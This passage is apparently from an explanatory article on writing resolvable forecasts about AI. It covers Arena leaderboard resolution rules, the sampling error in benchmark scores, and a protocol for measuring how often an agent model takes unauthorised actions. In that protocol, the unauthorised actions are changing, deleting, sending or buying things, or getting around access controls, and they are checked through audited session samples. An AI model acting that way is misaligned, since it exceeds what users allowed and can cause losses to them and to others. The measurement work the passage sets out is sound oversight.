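| Method changes | If Arena changes its calculation during the window, use only the readings from before or after the change, whichever are more numerous. If they are equal, use the later ones. |
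| Corrections | Corrected scores count if Arena publishes them by 7 January 2027. |
| Archive copy | The organiser saves the page in the Wayback Machine at every reading and publishes the links. |
| Disputes | An arbiter named in advance, with no stake in the result, decides by 21 January 2027. Nobody may change these terms after forecasting opens. |

The 10-point margin is there because averaging does little to reduce the sampling error in a score built from accumulated votes. Two equally good models with 10,000 votes each would differ by 10 points or more about one time in twelve. A 7-point lead, like Google's in November 2026, would count as "no clear leader". A market that has to pay somebody could then split the money.

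Suppose the scores then develop like this.

| Date | X's best model | Y's older model | Y's new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 December | 1550 | 1536 | – |
| 30 December | 1550 | 1536 | 1556 (1,100 votes) |
| 31 December | 1550 | 1536 | 1554 (1,900 votes) |
| 14 January | 1550 | 1536 | 1541 (12,000 votes) |

Company Y wins under the old wording because its new model is 4 points ahead at noon on 31 December. Under the new wording, that model has too few votes to be eligible, so Company X wins with a mean lead of 14 points. The later votes support this result.

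If the new model had instead settled at 1570, Y would have had the best model on 31 December, and the new wording would have resolved to the wrong company. The minimum of 10,000 votes makes this error more likely, and it would have excluded the model that led Arena on 18 November 2026 with 3,309 votes. A lower minimum would suit someone who mainly wants to know about new releases, though it would produce more false leads.

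### Rewriting "model Y does not take unauthorised actions"

Taken literally, this claim is false if the model takes one unauthorised action, and no amount of testing can prove it true. People often settle it with a snapshot instead, by checking whether the model completed its safety tests before release without an unauthorised action. The new wording replaces "does not" with a rate.

| Term | New wording |
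|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions with model Y contain an unauthorised action. |
| Source | The developer's full record of customers' agent sessions, from which an outside evaluator draws the sample. |
| Version | One exact release, with its standard instructions and tools. An update starts a new window. |
| Quantity | Sessions in which the model changes, deletes, sends or buys something, or gets around an access control, without permission. Several such actions in one session count once. |
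| Window | The first 90 days after release, from 1 March to 29 May 2027. |
| Minimum data | 10,000 sessions drawn at random from the whole window. The marking software must catch at least 95% of 300 known cases, and people read every session it flags. |
| Margin for a tie | True with 4 or fewer cases, false with 16 or more, and "not established" in between. |
| Severe cases | The claim is false if a single unauthorised action breaks into another organisation's system or causes a loss above $10,000. |
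| Outages | Leave out days without records. At least 60 days must remain. |
| Method changes | If the marking software changes, the evaluator marks the whole sample again. |
| Late evidence | A severe case from the window counts if it comes to light by 30 November 2027. |
| Archive copy | The evaluator keeps the sample for two years and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal later changes. |
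| Disputes | Three people decide. The developer and the evaluator choose one each, and those two choose the third. |

If the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 sessions would contain 10 cases on average. It would contain 4 or fewer about 3% of the time, and 16 or more about 5% of the time. If the marking software misses one case in twenty, the chance of recording 4 or fewer rises only to 4%.

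The row on severe cases adds an any-time rule because a low average can still include a failure as serious as a break-in at a hospital. The date for evidence is later because such incidents can take a long time to become known.

Suppose model Y completes 1,000 test runs in February without an unauthorised action, and the evaluator then finds 18 cases among the 10,000 sessions. The claim is true under the old wording and false under the new one. This can happen even if the model doesn't change, because a model that fails in 0.18% of sessions has about a one in six chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure.

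The claim could also be false under the old wording but true under the new wording. This would happen if the February tests produced a single failure and the evaluator found only 2 cases in 10,000 sessions, none of them severe.

The new wording requires far more work. If the software flags 2% of the sessions, people have to read 200 of them, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each. The developer must also give outsiders access to its records and protect its customers' privacy. The known cases may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the software would miss a larger share of real cases than it did in the test. The result comes three months after release at the earliest, so the developer still needs a test before release.

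### Reading a snapshot that someone else has chosen

It helps to find out who picked a snapshot's date. A company that announces a score on launch day has chosen the model, the test and the date, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. A calendar date set by outsiders is less likely to suit one company, though companies can still prepare for it.

Readings from a week before and a week after the snapshot are often easy to find in a web archive. If they agree with the snapshot, the exact date probably mattered little. If they don't, the cause may be a new release, a change in the source or ordinary noise. Google's Minerva, for example, was a new release that raised the MATH record on the day of a forecasting deadline.

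The margin of error matters most when two scores are close. The 3-point gap between Google's two leading models on 18 November 2026 was well within the margin of error, so that reading did not establish which was better. If a benchmark page gives no margin, it can be estimated roughly from the number of questions. A score of 60% on 100 questions could be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction.
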